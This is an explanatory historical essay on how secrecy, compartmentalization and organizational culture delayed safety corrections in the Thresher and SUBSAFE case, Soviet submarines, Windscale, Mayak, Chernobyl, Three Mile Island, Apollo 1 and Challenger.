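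The Navy acted on the *Thresher* inquiry long before it let the public read the records. In *Fifty-Seven Years Later*, Eatinger (2020) writes that the Navy began a declassification review in 1998 and had cleared up to 75% of the records by 2012, when it dropped its plan to publish them. James Bryant, a retired captain who had commanded a submarine of the same class, requested the records in April 2019 and sued that July, with Eatinger as his lawyer. His team told the U.S. Naval Institute (2020) that at the time the public could read only 19 of more than 1,700 pages of testimony. In February 2020 a judge ordered the Navy to start releasing records, and it released the first ones that September.

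The Navy was able to create SUBSAFE despite the delay because the people who wrote its rules had the inquiry's findings, but the delay limited what others could learn. Bryant said in USNI News' *Panel* (2021) that submarine safety instructors could now use the report in class, and that engineering students could use it too. The released testimony also added unflattering details about the Navy, such as the decision to stop testing joints.

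A more serious failure went unnoticed for 32 years. The Navy required strength and toughness tests on the steel castings that a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, supplied for submarine hulls. Elaine Thomas, the foundry's director of metallurgy, changed failing results to passing ones for more than 240 batches, about half of what the foundry made for the Navy. The steel went into 30 submarines. The judge who sentenced Thomas to 30 months in prison called her actions "a crime of pride and ego", according to the Department of Justice's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022).

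SUBSAFE auditors could not catch this by checking that every casting had a signed test result, because Thomas had forged the results. Someone had to compare the certificates with the original test records or test the steel again. In May 2017 a laboratory employee noticed altered test cards. According to the Department of Justice's *Bradken Inc. pays $10.8 million to settle False Claims Act allegations* (2020), the foundry's owner, Bradken, told the Navy but then suggested that the discrepancies were not fraud, and later admitted that this had slowed the Navy's investigation.

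By 2022 the Navy had spent nearly $14 million and 50,000 hours of engineering work assessing the risk. It kept the submarines in service and planned to monitor some of the substandard parts. Like the altered evidence at Malmstrom, the fraud deceived people who were entitled to the truth, so it seems to have had little to do with classification.

### The Soviet fleet

The Soviet Union also built its nuclear submarines in secret, and its crews suffered far more accidents:

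| Submarine | Year | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| K-19 | 1961 | A reactor lost its coolant and had no backup cooling system. Eight men died within weeks after improvising one. |
| K-27 | 1968 | An experimental reactor cooled by liquid metal failed, and radiation killed nine men. |
| K-219 | 1986 | Seawater leaked into a missile tube and reacted with the fuel. The submarine sank. |
| *Komsomolets* | 1989 | A fire sank the submarine and 42 men died, many of them in the cold water. |
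| *Kursk* | 2000 | A torpedo exploded and set off others. All 118 men aboard died. |

The Soviet Union and Russia built roughly 250 nuclear submarines and the United States about 200, so fleet size explains little of the difference.

Some of these accidents had precedents. K-219 had suffered a similar leak in 1973, after which the navy sealed the damaged tube and left the others in use. After K-219 sank, prosecutors charged its captain, but a new defense minister had the case dropped. The torpedo that destroyed *Kursk* in 2000 ran on concentrated hydrogen peroxide, which can decompose violently if it leaks. Britain had abandoned such torpedoes after one exploded aboard the submarine *Sidon* in 1955 and killed 13 men.

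Classifying designs does not by itself make a program unsafe, since both navies classified their designs and only one had this record. The comparison doesn't show that secrecy is harmless, because the navies differed in what else they kept secret. The US Navy announced the loss of *Thresher* at once, and its officers testified to a committee of Congress that summer. The Soviet navy hid K-19's accident from the public for almost thirty years. Soviet officers did not answer to an independent legislature, and they had less reason to fear that a disaster would become known.

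Hidden accidents explain at most part of the difference. Soviet leaders also rushed K-19 into service to catch up with the United States, and Soviet shipyards often did poorer work. The Soviet navy relied heavily on conscripts, who left after a few years, while American submariners were volunteers with long training. Even if the Soviet dictatorship had published every accident, it might still have built worse submarines.

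*Kursk* sank in 2000, after most official secrecy about accidents had ended. Soviet newspapers had argued openly about *Komsomolets* in 1989, and Russia had since gained an independent press, but neither had led the navy to stop using peroxide torpedoes. Naval officials at first blamed a collision with a foreign submarine and were slow to accept foreign help, but angry relatives and reporters made that story hard to sustain. The government raised most of the wreck, investigators traced the explosion to one of these torpedoes, and the navy then withdrew them from service.

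## Nuclear reactors in Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States

Reactors on land were much larger than those in submarines and endangered civilians in all three countries. The three governments told the public very different amounts about the danger. Britain announced its worst accident but withheld the full findings for thirty years. The Soviet Union hid accidents from the public and from many of its own engineers. The United States held public hearings on the safety of its power reactors, but a warning that could have prevented its worst accident never reached the operators.

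### The fire at Windscale

Britain built two reactors at Windscale, on the coast of northwest England, to make plutonium for bombs. Each was a huge stack of graphite with uranium in horizontal channels, and fans cooled it by blowing air through the channels and up a chimney. Graphite slows neutrons, but the neutrons also knock carbon atoms out of place, and the displaced atoms store energy that can later escape as sudden heat. After unexplained temperature rises in 1952, operators began periodically warming the graphite to release the energy gradually.

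The staff started one of these releases on October 7, 1957. The next day they thought it was dying away and heated the core again. Their instruments were suited to normal operation and missed the hottest parts of the graphite, and by October 10 the uranium was on fire. As at Rocky Flats a month earlier, carbon dioxide failed to put out the fire, and the staff used water despite the risk of an explosion.

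During the Windscale fire, filters at the top of the chimney caught much of the radioactive dust. The physicist John Cockcroft had insisted on adding them late in construction, and colleagues had called them his "folly". The usual estimate is that about 20,000 curies of iodine-131 still escaped, more than twice the presidential committee's figure for Hanford's secret Green Run. Within days of the fire, British officials had stopped the sale of milk from about 200 square miles of farmland.

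The Atomic Energy Authority, which ran the site, appointed a committee under William Penney, who had led the design of Britain's bomb. Hansard (1957), the record of parliamentary debates, lists the committee's other members as the deputy director of the Authority's research laboratory and two professors who advised the Authority on engineering, so none of the four was truly an outsider. The Authority's chairman had their *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile on 10 October 1957* by October 26.

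On November 8 Prime Minister Harold Macmillan told the House of Commons that he was anxious to give it "the fullest possible information". The document he published that day contained what he called "a less technical version" of Penney's report, according to Hansard. The original stayed secret until January 1988. A radio report from that month, summarized in Learning on Screen's *Windscale accident papers released* (1988), said Macmillan had ordered the rewriting after warnings that the original would damage public confidence in the nuclear industry. He also had a diplomatic motive, because he was trying to persuade the United States to resume sharing nuclear weapons information with Britain, and a report on British mistakes might have put Congress off.

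In Hansard (1988), an energy minister says that the newly released records held nothing about the causes or effects of the fire that was not already public. He was largely right about the physics. In Hansard (1986), an earlier minister cites a second published report, a 1958 technical evaluation of the reactors' design and operation. But the public version of the accident report blamed the accident partly on the operators' judgment, and the original made it clearer how little guidance they had received. They had only a brief memorandum on releasing the stored energy, not a detailed manual. The government was also slow to count the harm. Its radiation experts raised their estimate of cancer deaths in 1983, after an outside researcher pointed out that they had left out polonium, which the reactor had been making for bomb triggers.

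The secrecy hardly delayed the safety corrections, because the people responsible for them could read Penney's report. The Authority never restarted either reactor. Britain's later graphite reactors used carbon dioxide instead of air as coolant, and their graphite ran hotter, so it stored less energy. Further inquiries led the Authority to set up a stronger safety branch. In 1959 Parliament created an independent inspectorate for commercial reactors but exempted the Authority's own sites, so the Authority went on judging its own safety, much as the American weapons plants did.

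### The explosion at Mayak

On September 29, 1957, eleven days before the Windscale fire, a tank of liquid radioactive waste exploded at Mayak, the Soviet plutonium complex. Its cooling system had failed, the waste had dried out, and the remaining salts detonated. A local newspaper attributed the glow in the sky to the northern lights. The explosion released about 20 million curies of radioactivity. Most of it fell close to the tank, but about a tenth spread across the countryside. Over the next two years, the authorities moved about 10,000 people from their villages without telling them why.

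The exiled Soviet biologist Zhores Medvedev described the disaster in a British magazine in 1976. The chairman of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority dismissed the story as rubbish. Years earlier, American intelligence had received reports of an accident but had not published them. The Soviet government admitted the disaster in 1989.

### Why losing water raised the power

The Soviet Union's best-known power reactor, the RBMK, also used graphite to slow its neutrons. Water flowed up through more than 1,600 vertical tubes in the graphite, boiled as it passed the uranium fuel, and supplied steam to the turbines.

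In most Western power reactors, water both cools the fuel and slows the neutrons. If it boils away, the neutrons stay too fast to split uranium efficiently and the chain reaction dies down. In the RBMK, graphite did nearly all of the slowing, and the water's main effect on the neutrons was to absorb some of them. When the water turned to steam, it absorbed fewer neutrons, so the power rose, which boiled more water and raised the power further.

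Most neutrons leave a splitting nucleus at once, but a small fraction, fewer than one in a hundred, emerge seconds later. Engineers call this fraction β. If the surplus of neutrons in the chain reaction is smaller than β, the reaction cannot grow without the late neutrons, so the power rises slowly enough to control. A surplus larger than β is more dangerous because the power can multiply within a fraction of a second.

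The main source on the RBMK reactor's faults is *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), by a safety advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency. It reprints two Soviet investigations, one by a commission under the engineer Nikolai Shteynberg for the Soviet nuclear regulator. The reactor's designers had calculated that if the core lost all its water, reactivity would rise to about 2β and then fall until the reactor shut itself down. Later calculations indicated that reactivity would rise to about 5β and the reactor would not shut itself down.

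The reactors were safer with fresh fuel. Operators started a new reactor with extra neutron absorbers in some of the tubes and removed them as the fuel burned, which saved uranium. At the first RBMK, near Leningrad, the effect of steam on the chain reaction went from slightly negative with 211 absorbers to about +5β with 32. Plant staff measured this from 1973 onward, so the designers had evidence that their calculation was wrong.

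### Why the control rods could do the same

An RBMK's control rods absorbed neutrons. Most had a length of graphite hanging below the absorber to keep water out of the channel when the absorber was raised. Water absorbs some neutrons, so lowering the rod had more effect when the absorber replaced graphite than it would have had replacing water.

The graphite was about 4.5 meters long and the core was 7 meters tall. With a rod fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 meters of water above and below it. When the rod started down, the graphite pushed the water out of the bottom of the channel. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the chain reaction sped up at the bottom of the core while the absorber was only just entering at the top. The rods moved at 0.4 meters a second, so the graphite took about three seconds to push out the water below it, and a full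 insertion took 18 seconds.

If many rods were already partway in, their absorbers outweighed this effect. Operators therefore had to keep a reserve of absorbers in the core, measured as an equivalent number of rods. Research after the accident found that with a reserve of 30 rods, the emergency shutdown slowed the reaction strongly. With 15, it lowered reactivity by less than β, the delayed neutron fraction, in the first six seconds. With seven, it sped the reaction up for the first eight seconds.

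The shutdown was slow partly because the designers wanted it that way. An RBMK supplied so much of its region's electricity that they considered it unacceptable to drop all the rods at once, as was usual, so they designed the system to lower the power in a controlled way for almost every fault. An early draft of the design included rods long enough to span the core, but the final version shortened them.

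### Leningrad, 1975

On the night of November 30, 1975, operators at the Leningrad plant were taking one of two turbines out of service when one operator disconnected the wrong generator. The reactor shut down automatically. Xenon, a gas that absorbs neutrons, builds up in a reactor after a shutdown, so restarting it soon afterward requires pulling out most of the control rods. *The Leningrad nuclear power plant Accident (1975)* (Yusov, Sheretyuk and Karpukhina, 2024) describes what followed, mostly from memoirs. The crew wanted to make up for the mistake and protect their production bonus, so they broke the operating rules and raised the power. Only one region of the core started producing power again, and it overheated. A fuel tube burst, and the crew shut the reactor down. Workers later had to remove nearly a hundred damaged fuel assemblies, and estimates of the radioactivity released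 range from 137,000 to 1.5 million curies.

The plant belonged to the secretive ministry that made nuclear weapons, but the Ministry of Power was going to run most of the other RBMKs, including those at Chernobyl in Ukraine. According to Yusov and colleagues, the weapons ministry kept the Ministry of Power out of the investigation and did not let it read the findings. A Chernobyl engineer who was training at Leningrad went to the control room the next day and could not see the log, because the director had forbidden staff to share such information with the other ministry. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect in the tube. On December 1, before any investigation had begun, the government approved two more RBMKs for Chernobyl.

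Yusov and colleagues put more weight on the crew and the pressure to produce than on the design. One of their main witnesses was in the control room that night and blamed a colleague. The weapons ministry's own experts seem to have been more worried about the reactor. By May 1976 the Kurchatov Institute, the reactor's scientific manager, was calling for an additional, faster emergency shutdown system to counter the effect of steam. An official commission recommended only that the institute and the reactor's designers study the institute's calculations and do more, to test whether the existing system was adequate. Engineers switched to slightly richer fuel, which made the reactor steadier, and installed better automatic controls, but they did not build the faster shutdown system.

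The plants also received a rule that operators had to shut the reactor down if the reserve fell to 15 rods. Nuclear Engineering International explains that staff at Chernobyl and elsewhere thought the rule was meant to keep the power even across the core. The documentation did not mention that an emergency shutdown with too small a reserve could drive the reactor out of control.

### The warning from Ignalina

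In late 1983, engineers were starting up new reactors at Ignalina, in Lithuania, and at Chernobyl, where the new reactor was the plant's fourth. When they lowered control rods from the top one group at a time, the chain reaction sped up. On December 23, the Kurchatov Institute wrote that triggering the emergency shutdown might also speed up the reaction in some conditions, and that closer analysis would probably find other dangerous situations.

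On February 2, 1984, the institute that designed the reactor sent the plants a letter that accurately described the flaw. Forgotten Chernobyl, which published an English translation, credits the letter to Ignalina's operators, but the letter is on the institute's letterhead and signed by its deputy head. The mailing list includes Viktor Bryukhanov, the director of Chernobyl, who therefore had the description two years before the accident. Compartmentalization had kept the lesson of Leningrad from Chernobyl, but it cannot fully explain the accident.

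The letter was reassuring, however. The effect measured at Ignalina was at most 0.03β, and the designers called it "a known phenomenon". They argued that it would never appear in a real shutdown, because some rods would always be partway in. They proposed limiting operators to 150 fully withdrawn rods out of an RBMK's 211, and having engineers study a longer joint between graphite and absorber to remove the water below. According to the IAEA, nobody adopted the limit and "apparently the matter was forgotten". Shteynberg's commission found that even this limit would have allowed a reserve of three to five rods, which was far too small.

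The historian David Marples, quoted in Russian Life (2016), wrote that several Kurchatov scientists had also raised concerns in the early 1970s and that at least one official lost his job for drawing attention to the defects. Until 1984 the committee that supervised reactor safety belonged to the weapons ministry, which was responsible for the design, so scientists had no independent regulator to turn to. The reactor broke Soviet safety regulations, and its safety report did not list the violations.

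### Chernobyl

On April 25, 1986, the crew of Chernobyl's fourth unit began preparing to test whether a turbine slowing down after losing its steam could power the cooling pumps until the diesel generators started. Because the grid needed electricity, they held the reactor at half power for about eleven hours, and xenon built up. Shortly after midnight the power collapsed to 30 megawatts. They pulled out more control rods and raised it to 200 megawatts, well below the 700 the test plan called for. By then their reserve was about six to eight rods.

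They probably did not know this, because the computer that calculated the reserve was 50 meters from the control desk, took 10 to 15 minutes per calculation, and had become unreliable during the test. The water entering the core was close to boiling, so a small rise in power would produce a lot of steam.

The test began at 1:23:04 a.m. The pumps slowed, and more water turned to steam. At 1:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, for reasons investigators never established. Three seconds later alarms showed that the power was too high and rising too fast. Fuel tubes burst, and the steam lifted the reactor's 2,000-tonne lid.

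Two workers died that night, and 28 more people died of radiation sickness within months. The government announced the accident only on April 28, after Swedish instruments had detected the fallout. Many children nearby drank contaminated milk, and thousands of people exposed as children later developed thyroid cancer.

### How the blame moved

Soviet leaders heard about the design flaws within ten weeks of the accident. *Top Secret Chernobyl* (Savranskaya, 2020) concludes that by July the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, knew that the reactor was at fault. The records support this only in part. Boris Shcherbina, who led the government's investigation, reported "serious flaws in the design", but the National Security Archive's *CC CPSU Politburo Session July 3 1986* shows that he considered the operators' mistakes the main cause. Others at the meeting were harsher about the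 design. Notes published by the National Security Archive record someone telling Alexander Meshkov, an official of the weapons ministry, that the reactor was unreliable and that he had done nothing about it. On the evening of the accident, Meshkov had told a plant director that it was all a matter of following the operating rules.

In August the chemist Valery Legasov presented the Soviet account to an IAEA meeting in Vienna. The delegation was more open than many Western experts had expected. The Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes* reported that the delegation had admitted the danger of steam in the core. But the delegation left out the flaw in the control rods. The IAEA's advisory group relied on the Soviet account in its first report, INSAG-1, and mostly blamed the operators. Its 1992 report, INSAG-7, withdrew much of that blame.

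| The operators' conduct | 1986 report | 1992 report |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the reactor below 700 megawatts | The rules forbade it | No such rule existed |
| Let the power fall to 30 megawatts | An operator's error | Cause unknown |
| Blocked the shutdown that follows the loss of both turbines | It would have saved the reactor | Procedures required blocking it at low power, and it might only have destroyed the reactor sooner |
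| Disconnected the emergency cooling | A violation | The chief engineer could allow it and had done so. It did not affect the accident |
| Kept too few rods in the core | A violation | A violation, but they did not know that it made the shutdown dangerous |

The IAEA group still criticized the crew for changing the test on the spot when they couldn't reach the planned power, and for treating safety systems lightly. Some of the evidence that cleared them came from people with a stake in the outcome, including Anatoly Dyatlov, who had supervised the test and gone to prison for it. Shteynberg's commission, though generally sympathetic to the operators, counted the disconnected emergency cooling as a violation. The physics is also less certain than most retellings suggest. Three Soviet computer models showed the rods speeding up the reaction, but their estimates of the surge ranged from 3.5 to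 80 times the starting power, and none reproduced the runaway at the three-second mark.

The designers knew about the problem with the rods and had not fixed it. The advisory group called this "reprehensible" whether or not the rods caused the final surge. Western analysts apparently worked out the rod effect before Soviet experts confirmed it in 1987. The group wrote that its first report would have been different if the Soviet delegation had revealed the effect in Vienna.

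The temporary fixes took only weeks after the explosion, which suggests that the designers already understood much of the problem. Less than six weeks after the accident, they announced a plan to double the minimum reserve to 30 rods, keep nearly all of the rods at least 1.2 meters inside the core, and put extra absorbers back. Over the next few years, engineers replaced the rods with ones that left no water beneath them, cut the insertion time from 18 seconds to 12, and switched to richer fuel. They also added a separate set of 24 rods that drop in less than 2.5 seconds. The reactivity added by losing all the water fell from about 5β to about β. The Kurchatov Institute had called for a fast shutdown system in May 1976, so the correction lag was at least eleven years.

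Secrecy was one cause among several. Soviet engineers lacked the computing power to model such a large core, and managers rewarded output. Representatives of the Kurchatov Institute also said later that years of "accident free operation of military reactors" had convinced them that a reactor was safe if its instructions were correct. Accidents with naval reactors had already killed men aboard the submarines K-19 and K-27, so they may have meant only the reactors that made plutonium. If the designers did not take the naval accidents into account, the navy's secrecy may have helped to mislead them.

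### The American hearings on emergency cooling

American power reactors used water to slow their neutrons, so losing the water would stop the chain reaction. The core could still melt, because the radioactive products of fission keep giving off heat after a shutdown. In a large reactor, this heat starts at about 7% of full power, or roughly 200 megawatts. If a big pipe broke and the water escaped, an emergency system had to refill the core within minutes.

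In early 1971 the Atomic Energy Commission tested a small model of an emergency cooling system in Idaho, with electric heaters in a core nine inches across. Steam pressure held back the emergency water, and about 90% of it ran out through the simulated break without reaching the core. The model differed from a real reactor in important ways, so the test did not prove that real systems would fail. But the commission had been licensing reactors on the assumption that these systems would work, and it had little other evidence.

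The commission issued interim rules that June. Opponents of individual plants began raising the Idaho results at one licensing hearing after another, and the commission decided to settle the matter in a single national hearing. It ran from January 1972 to July 1973. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, represented many of the opponents. Its main questioners were the physicist Henry Kendall and the economist Daniel Ford, neither of whom was a reactor engineer.

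They made the most progress by questioning the commission's own experts. Two members of its regulatory staff, Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, had privately told their superiors that the evidence did not support the interim rules. Philip Rittenhouse, a researcher at Oak Ridge, testified about his doubts and named more than two dozen other specialists who shared them. The commission had publicly played down these doubts. Because the dissenters answered questions under oath in front of reporters, the commission could not withdraw their statements the way Sandia's managers had recalled Tom Brumleve's memorandum.

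In December 1973 the commission tightened its rules, requiring companies to show that after a pipe break the metal around the fuel would stay below 2,200°F, instead of 2,300°F, and that steam would not corrode more than 17% of its thickness. The correction came less than three years after the Idaho tests and about six years after 1967, when the commission's own task force urged more work on emergency cooling. Larger experiments with a real reactor, which began in 1978, showed that the systems worked better than the commission had assumed in its rules. The critics had probably overstated the danger, but they were right that the commission did not yet know how well the systems would work.

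The hearings also damaged the commission's standing as a regulator of an industry it was supposed to promote. Congress voted in October 1974 to split up the commission, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the licensing of civilian reactors the following January. The energy crisis was another motive, since Congress wanted a single agency for energy research.

### From Davis-Besse to Three Mile Island

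The hearings had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe. Much smaller leaks were more likely, and they confused operators in a way few people had studied.

On September 24, 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The valve sat on top of the pressurizer, a tank that keeps the reactor's water under pressure. Operators used the water level in this tank to judge how much water the whole system held. With a leak at the top, steam formed elsewhere in the system and pushed water into the tank, so its level rose while the reactor was losing water. The operators thought the system had too much water and turned off the emergency pumps. After about twenty minutes they noticed the open valve and closed off the line. The reactor had been at only 9% power, and the fuel was unharmed.

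In a memorandum on November 1, Joseph Kelly, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the reactor, proposed telling the company's customers not to turn off the pumps too early. His senior colleague Bert Dunn wrote in February 1978 that at higher power the same sequence could have uncovered the core and damaged the fuel. These warnings came from specialists, described a specific failure and included a remedy that would have cost almost nothing. The company's training staff worried that leaving the pumps on could cause other problems and asked another department to decide. That department had not given a clear answer by March 1979.

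People outside the company also gave parts of the same warning. Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at a government-owned utility, had worked out that the water level in the pressurizer could mislead operators during a small leak, and he sent his analysis to Babcock & Wilcox in 1978. James Creswell, an NRC inspector, spent more than a year trying to interest his superiors in the incident at Davis-Besse before he got a meeting with two of the commissioners on March 22, 1979.

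Six days later a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, another Babcock & Wilcox plant. A light in the control room showed that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators assumed it had closed. When the water level in the pressurizer rose, they cut back the emergency pumps. No one closed off the line for more than two hours. About half the core melted, according to the NRC, though the plant released little of the most dangerous radioactivity.

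None of this information was classified. The Davis-Besse operators had reported their incident to the NRC, and anyone could have read the report. But the NRC received thousands of such reports a year, and nobody had the job of finding the ones that mattered to other plants. The engineers' memoranda were internal company papers, so outsiders could not have pressed for an answer. Openness had worked in 1972 because Kendall and Ford already knew what to look for and could compel witnesses to respond. After the accident, the NRC told operators of similar plants within weeks not to trust the pressurizer level alone. The correction lag, measured from Kelly's memorandum, was about a year and a half. That was much shorter than the lag for the RBMK's rods, but both fixes came too late to prevent an accident.

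### Confidential reviews

A presidential commission that investigated Three Mile Island urged the industry to set its own higher standards, and in December 1979 the electric companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They had a strong common interest in safety, because another accident at any plant might have led the government to close them all. INPO collects reports of incidents, picks out the important ones and sends the lessons to every plant, which no one was doing in 1977. It also sends teams of experienced operators to inspect and grade each plant every couple of years.

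INPO keeps its grades and inspection reports confidential so that plant staff will speak freely. It relies on pressure from peers rather than from the public. At a private annual meeting, chief executives learn how their plants compare. A poor grade can also raise a company's insurance premiums. The advocacy group Public Citizen sued for INPO reports held by the NRC and lost in 1992. The judges reasoned that companies might stop sharing such reports voluntarily if the government released them.

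The typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and about one a year by the early 1990s. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations can't take all the credit for this improvement, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules and stationed inspectors at the plants.

INPO's private pressure sometimes worked only after the NRC acted publicly. INPO criticized the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC publicly ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the company's directors a scathing letter, and the company's top executives soon left. At Davis-Besse, both INPO's confidential reviews and the NRC's public inspections missed an acid leak that went on for years. In 2002 workers there found that the acid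 had eaten a hole the size of a football through the steel lid of the reactor, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure.

Soviet engineers could read the published findings on Three Mile Island. The IAEA's director general wrote in his foreword to the 1992 Chernobyl report that the Soviet Union had not acted on them. The lessons he listed included better training for operators, control rooms designed around the people who use them, and systematic study of incidents at other plants.

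## NASA's crewed spacecraft

NASA, the American civilian space agency, has worked in public since Congress created it in 1958. Anyone can watch its launches, read its budget and study the reports on its accidents. It has still lost three crews, in the Apollo 1 fire of 1967 and aboard the Space Shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. People at NASA or its contractors had documented the hazard before each accident.

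### Fire in pure oxygen

On January 27, 1967, Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee were on the launch pad in Florida rehearsing the launch of Apollo 204, which NASA later renamed Apollo 1. Their cabin held pure oxygen at 16.7 pounds per square inch, slightly above the outside air pressure, so it contained more than five times as much oxygen as ordinary air. A fire broke out, probably from an electrical arc near the floor. The hatch took at least 90 seconds to remove, and because it opened inward, the rising pressure held it shut. The cabin burst about 15 seconds after the crew reported the fire. Workers needed almost five minutes to get the hatch off, and by then the three men had died of asphyxiation.

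NASA commissioned research on fires in oxygen-rich cabins and published it in 1964. In September 1966 Hilliard Paige, an executive at General Electric, warned the manager of the Apollo spacecraft program in writing that the first fire in a spacecraft might well be fatal. But the earlier Mercury and Gemini spacecraft had used pure oxygen without a fire, and engineers believed they had removed every source of ignition from the Apollo cabin. They had also rejected a quick-opening hatch because it might open by accident in space.

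*Apollo 204 Accident* (1968), the report by the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences, blames overconfidence. The senators could find no other reason why hundreds of trained people, including the astronauts, had failed to recognize that the test was hazardous. Because nobody had classified the test as hazardous, no firefighters or doctors were standing by.

James Webb, NASA's administrator, appointed a review board the same day. Six of its eight members worked for the agency, so it was hardly more independent than William Penney's Windscale committee. But its report was harsh, and NASA published it in about ten weeks. Engineers then removed most of the flammable material from the cabin, designed a hatch that opened outward in seconds, and replaced 40% of the cabin's oxygen with nitrogen while the spacecraft was on the launch pad. NASA set up a flight safety office outside the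 program's chain of command, and Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, a group of experts, to review NASA's plans.

The first crew flew in the redesigned spacecraft in October 1968, less than two years after the fire and about four years after NASA's research on cabin fires. Apollo's estimated cost rose by $472 million, or about 2%, mostly because of the delay.

### The review that Congress had not seen

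The investigation of the fire also revealed that NASA had kept from Congress a severe critique of the management of North American Aviation, the company that built the spacecraft. Samuel Phillips, the Air Force general who directed Apollo, had led a review of the company in late 1965 and sent the critique to its president that December. NASA acknowledges that even Webb was apparently unaware of it.

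Senator Walter Mondale asked about the review in February 1967, and NASA officials replied that they knew of no such report. The committee later got a copy from an unofficial source. Officials then argued over whether Phillips had written a "report" or only notes, although Mondale counted at least ten places in the document where it was called a report. Mondale accused NASA of "swamping Congress with engineering details and starving it for policy and management information".

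The U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, which displays a Senate memo on Phillips's review, concludes that the review had little direct bearing on the fire. NASA's witnesses had also testified that the two were unrelated. Senators Edward Brooke and Charles Percy were less sure, because the spacecraft that burned had been on the production line during the review. They worried that Congress might never have learned about the company's problems without the fire.

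NASA had a reason for discretion, since contractors are more candid with a customer who does not publish every complaint, and the committee agreed that some details should stay private. But NASA could have given Congress the findings without publishing them. A week after the fire, according to Apollo Explorer's *Moonport*, the director of NASA's Florida launch center also told his staff to cooperate fully with the review board but not to discuss the disaster otherwise.

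### The seals on Challenger's boosters

The shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters were built in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint. At ignition, pressure inside the booster bent the joints slightly open, and the rings had a fraction of a second to spring into the gap before hot gas got through. In 1977 and 1978, engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters, warned that the joints opened too far and called for a redesign. The contractor, later known as Morton Thiokol, disagreed, and NASA kept the design.

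On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, hot gas burned away about a twentieth of an inch of one O-ring. The design allowed for no such damage, but similar damage occurred on later flights. The clearest warning came in January 1985, when a shuttle launched after three nights of record cold and gas eroded a primary O-ring and reached the backup. Engineers realized they needed data on how cold affected the rings, but collecting it had low priority because such cold seemed unlikely to return to Florida.

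On July 31, 1985, Roger Boisjoly, a seal specialist at Thiokol, wrote to the company's vice president for engineering. He warned that a joint failure would be "a catastrophe of the highest order" and asked for a dedicated team. He marked the memorandum "company private". Thiokol formed a team but gave it too little help. In August the company briefed NASA headquarters on the damage. It recommended faster work on a repair but advised that flights could continue.

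On the evening of January 27, 1986, 34 people at Thiokol and two NASA centers joined a teleconference about launching Challenger in record cold the next morning. Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the O-rings on a flight a year earlier in which they were damaged. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, objected, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" He had some reason to doubt the engineers' case, since gas had also got past an O-ring on a much warmer day. Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, admitted that he could not quantify the danger.

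The engineers could have made a stronger argument with data they already had. Their charts covered only flights with damaged rings. A presidential commission under William Rogers, a former secretary of state, later added the flights without damage:

| Temperature of the rings | Flights | Flights with damage |
|---|---|---|
| 66°F or warmer | 20 | 3 |
| 63°F or colder | 4 | 4 |

Thiokol's managers asked for a break to confer privately. One of them told the engineering vice president to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat". The managers voted without the engineers and reversed the recommendation. When a Marshall official asked whether anyone had anything to add, nobody spoke. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, no safety staff took part because no one had thought to call them. Marshall's managers also did not mention the dispute to the officials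 who gave final approval for the launch.

The next morning the air at the pad was 36°F, 15 degrees colder than at any earlier launch, and the coldest part of the joint that failed was about 28°F. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, and all seven people aboard died.

Richard Feynman, who had helped make Oak Ridge safer during the war, served on the Rogers Commission. In an appendix to its report, he compared estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100 and managers at 1 in 100,000. The chance of losing at least one shuttle in 25 flights would be 1 in 4,000 by the managers' estimate and more than 1 in 5 by the engineers'. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

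The investigation revealed information that NASA and Thiokol had not disclosed. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, stood up at a closed session and told the commissioners that the company had first recommended against launching. At a televised hearing, Feynman clamped a piece of O-ring rubber, put it in ice water, and showed that it did not spring back. Thiokol demoted McDonald, but after members of Congress threatened its contracts, it put him in charge of the redesign. His team added a third O-ring, heaters, and a metal lip that kept the joint from opening.

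Shuttles flew again in September 1988. NASA had taken more than ten years to correct the error after the Marshall engineers' warnings, and less than three years after the accident.

### How a departure becomes normal

After years in the records, Diane Vaughan found in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the managers had largely followed the safety rules. In 1985, for example, Mulloy formally restricted launches because of the seals and then waived the restriction before each flight, as the procedures allowed. Her view differed from what many people had concluded from the hearings, which was that managers had knowingly broken the rules to keep to the schedule and had hidden the danger.

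Normalization of deviance, as Vaughan described it, begins when engineers find something the design does not permit. They analyze it, decide that the system can tolerate it, and fly again. The next time it happens, they treat it as part of their experience. If the damage is somewhat worse but nobody dies, they extend the range they consider acceptable. Each step can look reasonable to the people taking it, who also see many flights with no damage. This can happen without anyone choosing to risk lives for the schedule.

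Vaughan also described "structural secrecy", in which an organization unintentionally hides information from its members. Specialists do not understand one another's evidence, and each level of management shortens what it receives. Senior managers at the shuttle's readiness reviews therefore saw conclusions without most of the doubts behind them. Compartmentalization is imposed by rule, but nobody had ordered this secrecy, so lifting a rule could not fix it.

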